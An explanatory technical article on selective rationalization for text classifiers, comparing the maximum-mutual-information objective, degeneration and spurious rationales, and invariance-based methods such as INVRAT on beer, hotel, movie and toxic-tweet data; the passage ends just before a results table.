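# Invariance, causal and distribution-matching regularizers for selective rationalization

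## Selective rationalization and two ways it fails

Selective rationalization is a way to build text classifiers that show which words a prediction rests on. A selector reads the whole text and keeps a small share of its words, called the rationale. A predictor then labels the text using only those words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design, which later papers call RNP and use as their baseline. In one example from the 2016 paper, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for look. A model that predicts this rating should also select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

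An explanation produced by running a separate procedure on a finished classifier can look sensible and still misdescribe what the classifier did. In a selective model, the predictor receives only the rationale, so the words outside it do not directly affect the predictor's output. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, count this guarantee, known as certification of exclusion, among the method's main advantages.

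The training data consist of texts and labels, with no marking of which words the selector should choose. Apart from limits on length and shape, the selector is trained only on whether the predictor gets the label right. Two kinds of bad rationale can also produce correct predictions, and researchers have proposed several extra training terms to rule them out.

Some papers call the selector a generator, extractor or explainer, and Lei and his co-authors called the predictor an encoder.

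### How the two parts train together

Let the text be X = (x₁, …, x_l), where l is the number of words. For each word the selector outputs a probability of keeping it, and a random draw from these probabilities gives a mask M = (m₁, …, m_l) of zeros and ones. The rationale is the product of the two, word by word:

Z = M ⊙ X = (m₁x₁, …, m_l x_l)

Dropped words become zeros and kept words stay in place, so the predictor receives some information about where the kept words stood in the text.

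In RNP the selector is a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions and tags each word as in or out. Lei and colleagues trained the predictor to match numerical ratings, with squared error as the loss. Most later work uses two classes, positive and negative, with cross-entropy as the loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. Training adjusts the selector and predictor together to minimize the expected loss. Since a random draw has no gradient, Lei and colleagues sampled masks, computed the loss for each, and shifted the selector's probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. Many later papers instead use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of the draw that lets gradients through.

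Without further limits the selector could keep everything. The original paper added a penalty on the number of kept words and on the number of switches between keeping and dropping. The form now in general use sets a target s for the share of words, the sparsity level:

Ω(M) = λ₁ | ‖M‖₁ / l − s | + λ₂ Σₜ | mₜ − mₜ₋₁ |

Here ‖M‖₁ is the number of ones in the mask, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the researcher sets. The sparsity term grows as the selected share moves away from s in either direction. The continuity term is smaller for phrases than for scattered words. In a 140-word review with s = 10%, selecting fourteen adjacent words in the middle produces two switches, while selecting fourteen isolated words produces 28.

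### The maximum mutual information criterion

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, describe what this training looks for as the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before one has seen anything, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows the rationale. Mutual information is the difference between them, the amount that the rationale reveals about the label:

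I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) depends only on the data, so the rationale with the greatest mutual information is the one that minimizes H(Y|Z). That quantity has no direct readout. The predictor's cross-entropy stands in for it, because cross-entropy never falls below H(Y|Z) and equals it for the best possible predictor. The working objective is then

min over selector and predictor of H_c(Y, Ŷ) + Ω(M),

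where Ŷ is the predictor's output on Z and H_c is the cross-entropy.

Any text that predicts the label within the word budget satisfies this objective, regardless of the text's meaning. RNP still did well in its first tests. Between 80% and 96% of the words it selected were in sentences about the right aspect of the beer, compared with 65% to 88% for a model that ranked words by attention weights. Those tests favored RNP because the data had been filtered to weaken the most obvious shortcuts, and because numerical ratings give a selector more information than binary labels do.

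### Spurious rationales

A spurious rationale is text that correlates with the label in the data without being the reason for it. In Chang and colleagues' example, a beer review describes appearance, smell and palate and closes with an overall verdict, and the task is to explain a positive smell score. Only the passage on smell explains the score, but the passage on palate and the verdict also predict it, because palate and smell tend to be good or bad together and the verdict sums up everything.

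Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) quantify this with a small model of beer reviewing in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. A hidden factor, such as whether the beer comes from a reputable brand, affects both taste and smell. Only the comments on smell influence the smell label. Suppose good and bad brands are equally common and every link in the model holds with probability 0.9. A favourable taste comment then makes a good brand 90% likely. That makes a favourable smell comment 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% likely, and a positive smell label 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 75.6% likely, so a predictor that received only the taste comments would get about three in four smell labels right.

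In this model the smell comments would predict the label more accurately, at 90%, so the MMI criterion would still select them if training found the true optimum. In a harder case, Chang and colleagues chose probabilities under which the smell passage, the palate passage and the verdict each predict the label exactly 90% of the time, so the criterion favors none of them. With real data it could well favor the wrong passage, since a ten-word verdict may be more informative about the label than a long description of aromas.

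Training can also settle on a poor passage when a better one exists. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named this obstacle interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) explains that the predictor sees only the passages the selector picks and fits itself to those. When the selector tries a better passage, the predictor hasn't trained on it and may produce a higher loss than it did on the worse one, so the selector returns to the worse passage.

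### Degenerate rationales

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described a different failure, called degeneration, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose the full text always reveals the label. A selector could then keep only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one, and the predictor could get every label right just from which end of the text the word came from. This one-word rationale is as compact as possible, and it is sufficient in the sense that it predicts the label as well as the whole text does, but it explains nothing.

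The usual example from real data comes from *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The writer of a negative beer review marks off its parts with hyphens, "a -" for appearance and "s -" for smell, and complains under smell that "stale cereal grains dominate". RNP selected a single "-" as the rationale and correctly predicted a negative aroma score. *FR* traces this to early training, when the selector picks more or less at random and happens to keep hyphens in some negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate those hyphens with the negative label. Because the selector gets its feedback from this predictor, it then keeps hyphens in more of the negative reviews and drops them from the positive ones. By the end, a hyphen in the rationale means "negative" and its absence means "positive", however common hyphens are in reviews of both kinds. Later papers by members of the same group call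 such examples cherry-picked, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, state the condition exactly. A pattern T is trivial if it tells one nothing about the label in the data: P(Y|T) = P(Y). Under a particular selector g, the same pattern can nevertheless satisfy

P(Y = 1 | T = t₊, g) > P(Y = 1),

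where t₊ is the value of the pattern that g tends to pick in positive texts. Independence in the data does not imply independence given the selector. RNP estimates H(Y|Z) from pairs of rationales and labels that the selector itself has produced, and so any code that the selector builds into its choices counts as information about the label.

Such a code works only if the selector can already predict the label fairly well. The selector encodes its prediction in the mask, and the predictor decodes it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that jointly trained selectors in general can encode a prediction in the choice of features, so the predictor doesn't need the features' values. If the penalty on the size of the selection rises with every added feature, the optimum is a code that uses a single feature. The original sparsity penalty, which is meant to keep rationales readable, therefore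 encourages such codes. A target share such as 10% removes this incentive, but the selector can still encode the label in some of the selected features and use the rest as filler.

The two failures differ in where the correlation comes from. Without the selector, taste comments still predict the smell score because the two are linked in the reviews, but the hyphen predicts nothing. A selector could invent such a code even in a dataset with no spurious correlations. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* calls the two correlations "feature correlation" and "mask correlation", and derives a single criterion against both from d-separation, a rule for determining independence from a causal graph. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* instead treats degeneration as part of a broader problem, "rationale shift", in which the meaning of the rationale drifts away from that of the full text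 while the predictions stay accurate. One model can have both failures at once, for example by selecting taste comments in positive reviews and punctuation in negative ones.

### The beer and hotel reviews

Nearly all the research tests its methods on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. The dataset has about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words, with ratings for appearance, smell (or aroma), palate, taste and overall impression. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, and 79.1% between taste and overall. Expecting this to confuse the model, they made a filtered subset for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression to predict the aspect's rating from the other four, then selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors until the correlation within the subset rose sharply. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped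 taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50%.

These subsets are the decorrelated beer reviews, and the unfiltered data are the correlated ones. The filter weakens the correlation between aspects without removing it, so spurious rationales remain possible in the decorrelated reviews, though they predict the label less well. Chang and colleagues deliberately returned to the correlated data because the correlation that had led others to avoid it makes it a good test of whether a method can leave out text about the wrong aspect. A good result on decorrelated reviews mainly shows that a method avoids degeneration.

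The second collection consists of hotel reviews with star ratings for location, service and cleanliness, and has less correlation between aspects. In both collections researchers turn high and low ratings into positive and negative labels, discard the middle, and train a separate model for each aspect. The FR paper by Liu and colleagues gives these sizes, with the beer reviews in their decorrelated version:

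| Aspect | Training reviews per class | Annotated reviews (positive / negative) | Share of words marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer: palate | 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel: location | 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel: service | 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

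### What token F1 measures

The annotations are only for testing. Precision P is the share of selected words that annotators also marked, recall R is the share of marked words that the selector found, and token F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). If annotators marked 20 words and the selector kept 14, 10 of which overlap, then P is 71%, R is 50% and F1 is 59%.

The score depends heavily on the sparsity level. Annotators marked 18.5% of the words for beer appearance, so a selector limited to 10% can find only slightly more than half of them, and its F1 cannot exceed about 70% even if every choice is right. Scores are comparable only between methods that select about the same share of words. The beer scores also come almost entirely from positive reviews, as the table shows, so a code that places its mark in negative reviews would have little direct effect on them.

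Token F1 measures agreement with annotators, which the literature calls plausibility. It is a rather coarse measure for the beer reviews, because the annotators labelled whole sentences by the aspect they cover. Any word in a smell sentence counts as correct, whether or not it carries an opinion. In the hyphen example, the marked passage is "s - stale cereal grains dominate", so a selector that picked only that hyphen would have perfect precision on the review but very low recall.

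Token F1 cannot test faithfulness, which is whether the prediction really depends on the rationale. The architecture guarantees this only for the predictor, which receives nothing but the rationale. The selector has access to the whole text, and when it passes the predictor a code, the reasons for the prediction are inside the selector, where no one can inspect them. If the rationale is a single hyphen, it accurately shows what the predictor used but does not explain why the review counts as negative. A low F1 also does not identify the type of failure, because a taste comment and a stray hyphen can both score zero on a smell label.

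### Why accuracy detects neither failure

Training maximizes the accuracy of predictions made from the rationale, and both failures can produce high accuracy. A spurious rationale still works on held-out reviews from the same source because the aspects are correlated in the same way. A degenerate rationale also still works because the selector runs at test time too and continues to encode the label in its selection.

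The experiments show that validation accuracy can fail to reveal poor rationales. On the correlated beer reviews, with a rationale of ten adjacent words for appearance, Chang and colleagues measured a validation accuracy of 75.20% for RNP and 75.65% for their own method, which adds a penalty based on invariance. Token F1 was 8.07% for RNP and 29.43% for their method. With twenty words, the competing model with the highest accuracy, 82.56%, had an F1 of 14.47%, while their method had an accuracy of 81.30% and an F1 of 53.48%. Accuracy differed this little even though the validation reviews came from the half of the data in which aspects correlate least, where relying on the wrong aspect should reduce accuracy most.

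For degeneration, the FR paper reports an experiment that plants a code deliberately. Before joint training, the authors taught the selector to keep or drop the first word of each review according to the label. They stopped this pretraining at various levels of success, and then trained the selector together with a fresh predictor in the usual way, on beer palate. RNP's results were:

| How well the planted code matched the label | Accuracy after joint training | Token F1 |
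|---|---|---|
| No planted code | 90.0% | 65.5% |
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9% |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7% |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8% |

Rationale quality falls sharply while accuracy varies by only a few points, and among the four models with a planted code, the one with the worst rationales is the most accurate. Because the code was planted artificially, this doesn't show that ordinary training leads to the same failure, but another result in the paper suggests that it sometimes does. With three-layer networks and no planted code, RNP classified hotel cleanliness with 97.0% accuracy but a rationale F1 of 9.4%. When the selector and predictor shared all three layers, accuracy was again 97.0% and rationale F1 was 38.3%.

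To study how the loop begins, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector on the sparsity and continuity penalties alone, so that it kept a random 10% of each review, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over to validation data, which suggests memorization, since the selector had received no signal about the labels and could not encode them in its selections. The experiment shows how readily a predictor fits noise. A selector that learns from such a predictor can turn the noise into a code that does carry over.

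A selector can be checked without annotations by examining the words it left out. Yu et al. (2019) trained an extra predictor on these words for a selector that also received a full-text classifier's guess at the label, which makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. On beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, the rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, practically the same as the full text. The unselected words gave 85.8%, so nearly all the evidence had stayed outside the rationale. Yu et al. therefore trained the selector to meet a comprehensiveness condition, which requires the unselected words to predict the label clearly worse than the rationale does.

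That condition discourages codes but can make spurious rationales worse. If palate comments predict the smell score and the selector leaves them out, the unselected text can predict the score too, so training pushes the selector to include them. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues left this model out of a test on movie reviews with added punctuation that correlated with the label. The model would have had to select the added punctuation to keep it out of the extra predictor's input.

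A remedy for one failure therefore does not necessarily fix the other. Some remedies require data from several environments, meaning subsets in which the shortcuts differ in strength, and others require a classifier trained on the full text. For each term that researchers have added to the MMI objective, the question is which of the two failures it can penalize and what data or models it needs to do so.

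## Invariance across environments

The strength of a shortcut tends to vary with the source of the data. Smell and palate scores for beers may be strongly correlated in one group of breweries and weakly correlated in another, but in both groups praise for the smell goes with a high smell score. Invariance methods exploit this difference by training on data divided into environments and penalizing rationales whose relation to the label changes between them.

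The idea comes from causal inference. When an experimenter interferes with other variables but leaves the target alone, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) uses this fact to look for the causes. It collects every set of variables whose relation to the target is the same in all environments, and with high probability the set of direct causes is one of them.

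### Invariant risk minimization

That procedure needs a list of measured variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to networks that learn their own features from raw inputs such as pixels. In its motivating example, a network has to tell cows from camels. Cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A network trained on the pooled pictures can rely on the grass. Keeping the two sets separate shows that the link between grass and cows varies between countries, which marks it as spurious.

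A small regression from the same paper shows the mechanism:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. Suppose that σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares then gives these coefficients for predicting Y:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
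| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. A model that uses both inputs predicts better in training and puts nearly all its weight on the effect, X₂. If something other than Y sets X₂ in a new environment, that model's error has no upper limit.

To state the principle in general, write Φ for the part of the network that computes features, w for the classifier on top, and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) then solves

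min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), such that w is the best classifier on Φ in every environment e.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition means that the average label for given features is the same in every environment. It's hard to impose directly, because each constraint contains an optimization of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

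In this version Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number that multiplies it. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some environment, the predictor isn't optimal there and the gradient is not zero. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and invariance.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on colored images of handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit, with 25% of labels flipped at random. The color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A network trained the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained only on gray images. IRMv1's predictions still varied somewhat between environments, mostly where the network's output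 was extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because those regions contain few examples, which makes small differences between environments hard to estimate.

The approach assumes that the average label, given the values of its causes, is the same in every environment. Everything else may change, including how common each cause is and how strongly the effects depend on the label.

### Three passages that predict equally well

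Chang and colleagues brought this principle to selective rationalization in a method called INVRAT. Their case for it rests on the example in which three parts of a beer review each predict the smell score 90% of the time. All the variables are binary:

- X₁ is the passage on smell. It is favorable with probability 0.5, and the smell score Y agrees with it with probability 0.9.
- X₂ is the overall verdict. The score influences it, and it agrees with Y with probability 0.9.
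- X₃ is the passage on palate. It has the same value as X₁ and X₂ when they agree, and is a fair coin toss when they don't.

X₃ therefore behaves like a copy of X₁ or X₂ picked at random, so it also agrees with Y with probability 0.9, although only X₁ is a reason for the score.

No amount of data from this one environment can show that X₁ is the cause and X₂ the effect. The two err independently of each other once Y is known, which gives the following probabilities for either value of Y:

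| Which of the two agrees with Y | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Only X₁ | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Only X₂ | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

Swapping X₁ and X₂ exchanges the two middle rows, which have the same probability. X₃ depends on X₁ and X₂ in the same way, so the swap doesn't affect it either. The joint distribution is therefore unchanged:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, y) = p(x₂, x₁, x₃, y)

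Any score computed from this distribution is the same for X₁ and X₂, whether it measures mutual information, the predictive power of the unselected words or a conditional independence. A criterion could still rule out X₃, which adds nothing once X₁ and X₂ are known, but preferring the smell passage to the verdict requires information from outside the distribution.

Pooling several environments doesn't help without recording which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two processes. In the first, X₁ causes Y and agrees with it 75% of the time, while X₂ is an effect of Y that agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, X₂ causes Y and agrees with it 85% of the time, while X₁ is an effect that agrees with Y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When the environments are of equal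 size, the two processes produce exactly the same pooled data. The paper also proves more generally that, without further assumptions, pooled inputs and labels are not enough to identify the invariant features.

Environment labels resolve the ambiguity. Lin's team built an image dataset from each of the two processes. The cause is the digit's shape in the first dataset and its color in the second. IRM, which received the environment labels, had a test accuracy of 66.4% on the first and 84.7% on the second, compared with 14.5% and 80.1% for ordinary training.

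### Adding a second environment

Now let 60% of smell passages be favorable in a second environment, and leave every other probability as it was. Positive scores become more common there:

P(Y = 1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A favorable verdict is then stronger evidence of a positive score than before:

P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.926

By the same calculation, the score is negative with probability 0.867 when the verdict is unfavorable. For the palate passage, the probabilities shift about half as far, to 0.912 for a favorable verdict and 0.883 for an unfavorable one. For the smell passage, both stay at 0.9 because the score still depends on that passage in the same way.

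Chang and colleagues turn this into a constraint. Let E be the environment. They look for the rationale that maximizes I(Y; Z) within the word budget, subject to

Y ⊥ E | Z,

which means that once one knows the rationale, the environment carries no further information about the label. In terms of entropy, the condition is H(Y|Z) = H(Y|Z, E). Extra information can't raise the average uncertainty, so H(Y|Z) is never the smaller of the two, and their difference measures how far a rationale is from being invariant.

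With the two environments mixed in equal parts, the example gives these values:

| Rationale | H(Y given Z), in bits | H(Y given Z and E), in bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell passage, X₁ | 0.4690 | 0.4690 | 0 |
| Verdict, X₂ | 0.4673 | 0.4656 | 0.0017 |
| Palate passage, X₃ | 0.4686 | 0.4682 | 0.0004 |

On the pooled data, the verdict predicts the score slightly better than the smell passage, so the MMI criterion alone now selects the verdict. If the loss includes the difference as a penalty multiplied by λ, the smell passage has the lower loss only when λ is above about 0.99.

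A difference of 0.0017 bits is hard to measure. INVRAT trains on batches of 500 reviews. Even with perfectly trained predictors, the difference measured on one batch would have a standard deviation of about 0.003 bits, nearly twice the true difference. Over 10,000 reviews, the size of the beer training set in the INVRAT experiments, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0007 bits, and the verdict's penalty begins to be distinguishable from noise, though the palate passage's does not. Real rationales also take far more than two values, so the predictors' errors add to the noise.

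Theory points to the same difficulty. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyzed how much data IRM needs when the invariance condition may fail by a small amount ε. For linear and polynomial models with confounders or effects among the inputs, they proved that IRM comes within a distance proportional to √ε of the ideal predictor, using on the order of 1/ε² examples. Under these bounds, halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. Ordinary training remains biased in these cases however much data it has. The bounds don't apply directly to text networks, but they suggest that environments should differ as much as possible.

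The invariance constraint also admits rationales that contain more than the cause. In this example, the smell passage and the verdict together satisfy it exactly, because the second environment changes only how often the smell passage is favorable. The pair leaves 0.258 bits of uncertainty, against 0.469 for the smell passage alone, so a selector with room for both would keep both, whatever the value of λ. The pair would violate the constraint if another environment changed how closely the verdict follows the score. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* that a finite set of environments may admit invariant predictors other than the causal one.

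### The three players in INVRAT

Neither entropy is directly observable, so INVRAT estimates each with a predictor. It trains three networks:

- the selector g, which produces the rationale Z from the text;
- an environment-agnostic predictor f_i, which predicts Y from Z;
- an environment-aware predictor f_e, which predicts Y from Z and the environment E.

Both predictors minimize their own cross-entropy on the rationales that the selector currently produces. Call the lowest losses they can reach L_i* and L_e*. With networks that are flexible enough, L_i* equals H(Y|Z) and L_e* equals H(Y|Z, E). The selector then minimizes

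L_i* + λ h(L_i* − L_e*),

in addition to the usual limits on length and continuity. The first term is the MMI objective. The second is large when knowing the environment helps the prediction. If the selector picks the verdict, for example, f_e can learn to trust a favorable verdict more in the second environment, and its advantage over f_i becomes the selector's penalty.

The function h must be convex and non-decreasing, and strictly increasing for positive values. Two choices are h(t) = t and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In theory the gap is never negative, but it can become negative during training, when f_e may temporarily be the worse predictor. With h(t) = t, the selector could then lower its loss by choosing words on which f_e does even worse. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021), a later application of INVRAT, uses ReLU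 to make the penalty zero when the gap is negative.

One can write the whole procedure as a minimax game:

min over g and f_i, max over f_e, of L_i(g, f_i) + λ h(L_i(g, f_i) − L_e(g, f_e))

The selector cooperates with the environment-agnostic predictor and plays against the environment-aware one. In practice, training alternates between the networks, updating each for a few gradient steps while the others stay fixed. After training, only g and f_i are used, so a new text needs no environment label.

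INVRAT's penalty has the same purpose as the gradient term in IRMv1. The IRMv1 term compares the predictor only with rescaled versions of itself, while INVRAT compares it with a full network that has access to the environment. This difference matters because *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* traces failures of IRMv1 on simple problems to the gap between its linear form and the full principle. Lin and colleagues use a penalty of the same form as INVRAT's, but with a separate classifier for each environment instead of one that takes the environment as an input.

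This penalty can be zero even for degenerate rationales. If a code like the hyphen always gives the right label, both entropies are zero and so is their difference. An imperfect code also incurs no penalty if each of its signals is equally reliable in every environment. The penalty does discourage a code based on a shortcut, such as one in which the selector reads the verdict and encodes it, because the reliability of that code would vary across environments. A code based on the genuine evidence is highly accurate and incurs no penalty.

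### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues also give a reason to want invariant rationales even when explanation isn't the goal. They consider a predictor trained in one environment and tested in another that an adversary designs. The adversary can choose how often the smell passage is favorable, how the verdict depends on the smell passage and the score, and how the palate passage depends on the other two, but it can't change P(Y|X₁). They prove that the rationale X₁ has the lowest worst-case loss of any subset of {X₁, X₂, X₃}.

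The proof has three steps. First, for any candidate rationale, the adversary can make the verdict and the palate passage independent of the score, so that only X₁ carries information about it. Second, the test loss is a cross-entropy between the true and the learned probabilities, so it can't be lower than the uncertainty about the score that remains given X₁. Third, X₁ alone reaches this minimum, because the rule learned in training still holds and the adversary can't raise the loss by changing the other two passages. Any other subset therefore has a worst-case loss at least as high.

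In the example, a predictor trained in the first environment on the smell passage has a loss of 0.469 bits in every environment the adversary can construct. If the predictor is trained on the verdict instead, the adversary can raise its loss to 3.32 bits by making the verdict always contradict the score. A predictor trained on both the smell passage and the verdict has a worst-case loss of 1.54 bits. The smell passage therefore ranks above the pair under the theorem, whereas the pair did better on the INVRAT objective in the two training environments above.

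The theorem assumes enough data, a flexible enough predictor, training that reaches the global optimum, and the causal graph of the example. It shows which rationale would be best against an adversary, but not that the three-player game will find it. It also compares only fixed choices, such as always keeping the smell passage, so it doesn't rule out a selector that encodes the label by picking different words for different labels.

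### Movie reviews with planted punctuation

The first experiment used 25,000 IMDB movie reviews, labelled positive or negative, for training. Chang and colleagues split them at random into two environments and added a punctuation mark to the start of each review. In the first environment, 90% of positive reviews began with a comma and the rest with a full stop, and the proportions were reversed for negative reviews. The second environment used 70% instead of 90%. The mark corresponds to X₂ because it depends on the label.

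In the test data the figures were 10% and 30%, so a model that had learned to rely on the mark would usually be wrong. In the validation data the figure was 50%, so the mark carried no information.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews in which the rationale included the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Classifier on the full text | 82.90% | 78.00% | 100% |
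| INVRAT | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0% |

INVRAT never selected the mark, and its accuracy held up when the correlation reversed. It also beat the classifier with access to every word, because that classifier had learned to use the mark too.

This is a favorable test because the random split ensured that the environments differed only in the mark, and that difference was large. The entropy difference for a rationale consisting of the mark is about 0.047 bits, roughly 28 times the difference for the verdict in the three-variable example.

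The second advantage is the validation data, which Chang and colleagues used to choose λ, the function h, the number of steps per player, the number of training epochs, and the weights on length and continuity. Selecting the mark does not help a model on those reviews, so this tuning already favored models that ignored it. RNP was tuned the same way, which makes the comparison between the methods fair, but RNP has no setting that directly controls its use of shortcuts. A user who could hold out only reviews like the training data would see higher accuracy from models that used the mark, and might well choose too small a λ.

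### Correlated beer reviews

The second experiment used real correlations. Chang and colleagues sorted the correlated beer reviews by the error of a linear regression that predicted the target aspect's rating from the other aspects' ratings, excluding the overall rating. The quarter with the smallest errors became one training environment, and the next quarter became the other. Each contained 5,000 reviews, half of them positive. The validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors, where the shortcut is weakest, so model selection again favored rationales about the target aspect.

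In the three-variable example, equal numbers of positive and negative reviews would defeat the method. Balancing the labels in the second environment returns prediction from the verdict to 0.9 and shifts prediction from the smell passage to 0.867 and 0.926, so the verdict looks like the invariant feature. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that dividing data according to arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance one is looking for. The beer experiment has to rely instead on the difference between environments in how strongly the aspects are correlated.

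All the models selected a single run of 10, 20 or 30 adjacent words. For this, the selector scores every position and keeps the stretch that begins at the highest score. The baselines did much worse under the usual penalties on length and continuity. Besides RNP, the comparison included the three-player model of Yu and colleagues, which trains an extra predictor on the unselected words. The token F1 scores, in percent, were:

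| Aspect | Words selected | RNP | Model with a predictor on unselected words | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
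| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

INVRAT scored highest in eight of the nine settings and was 0.21 points behind in the other. Its lead was very large for appearance and much smaller for aroma, where it was 6.81 points ahead of the next best model at 20 words and 5.73 points ahead at 30.

The shortcuts became less common but did not disappear. With 20 words for aroma, INVRAT's precision was 42.72%, so more than half of the words it selected were outside the sentences about aroma. For appearance, precision was 58.03%. For palate, going from 20 to 30 words should make it easier to cover the marked sentences, yet recall fell from 52.75% to 46.91% and precision from 44.04% to 26.51%, so the longer selections were often in a different part of the review. A poor local optimum could explain this drop. According to the final version of the paper, training from several random starting points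 helps to avoid such optima. The table gives one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Other groups later reran INVRAT with different settings and got less favorable results.

Chang and colleagues also had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read a rationale with the rest of the review hidden and guess which aspect it was about. On 400 held-out reviews per aspect, INVRAT's rationales led to the most correct guesses for every aspect and length. The test measures the failure INVRAT is designed to prevent quite directly, since a passage on palate selected to explain an aroma score would lead the reader to the wrong answer. It is less informative about whether the passage explains the score. For example, one aroma rationale printed in the paper includes the words "as for aroma", which identify the aspect without expressing any opinion of the beer.

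## Where environments come from and when invariance is not enough

INVRAT needs an environment label for every training text, so its results depend on how someone divided the data. One way to create environments is to plant a shortcut at known rates, as Chang and colleagues did with punctuation in the movie reviews, but this only works for a shortcut the researcher invented.

The beer experiment used real shortcuts and divided the reviews by the error in predicting the target aspect's rating from the other aspects' ratings. This split requires separate ratings for several aspects of each text, which few datasets have. It also uses the target aspect's own rating, because the error is measured from that rating. Chang and colleagues mention that the reviews could also be divided by brand, since some beers are better in appearance and others in palate, but they did not use this split in their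 experiments.

A third approach divides texts by features that people already suspect are shortcuts. The main example is a study of toxic tweets.

### Tweets divided by vocabulary and dialect

Classifiers for toxic language often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority, contain a swear word or use African American English. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. They sorted suspect words into three lists. The correlation between the presence of a listed word and the toxic label is 0.04 for neutral mentions of minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim", 0.26 for possibly offensive terms for minorities, and 0.67 for other swear words.

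In *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, Chuang, Gao and colleagues trained INVRAT on these tweets, using two ways of dividing them into environments. The lexical version had one environment for each of the three word lists and a fourth for tweets that matched none. The dialect version used a topic model to sort tweets into African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. The selector and the two predictors were each a copy of RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model. The target sparsity level was 20%, and the weight λ on the invariance penalty was 10.

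The measure of bias is the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic tweets with a given feature that the classifier flags as toxic. Performance is the F1 score for detecting toxic tweets, not token F1. The table gives both as percentages averaged over three runs, with F1 before the slash and the false positive rate after it.

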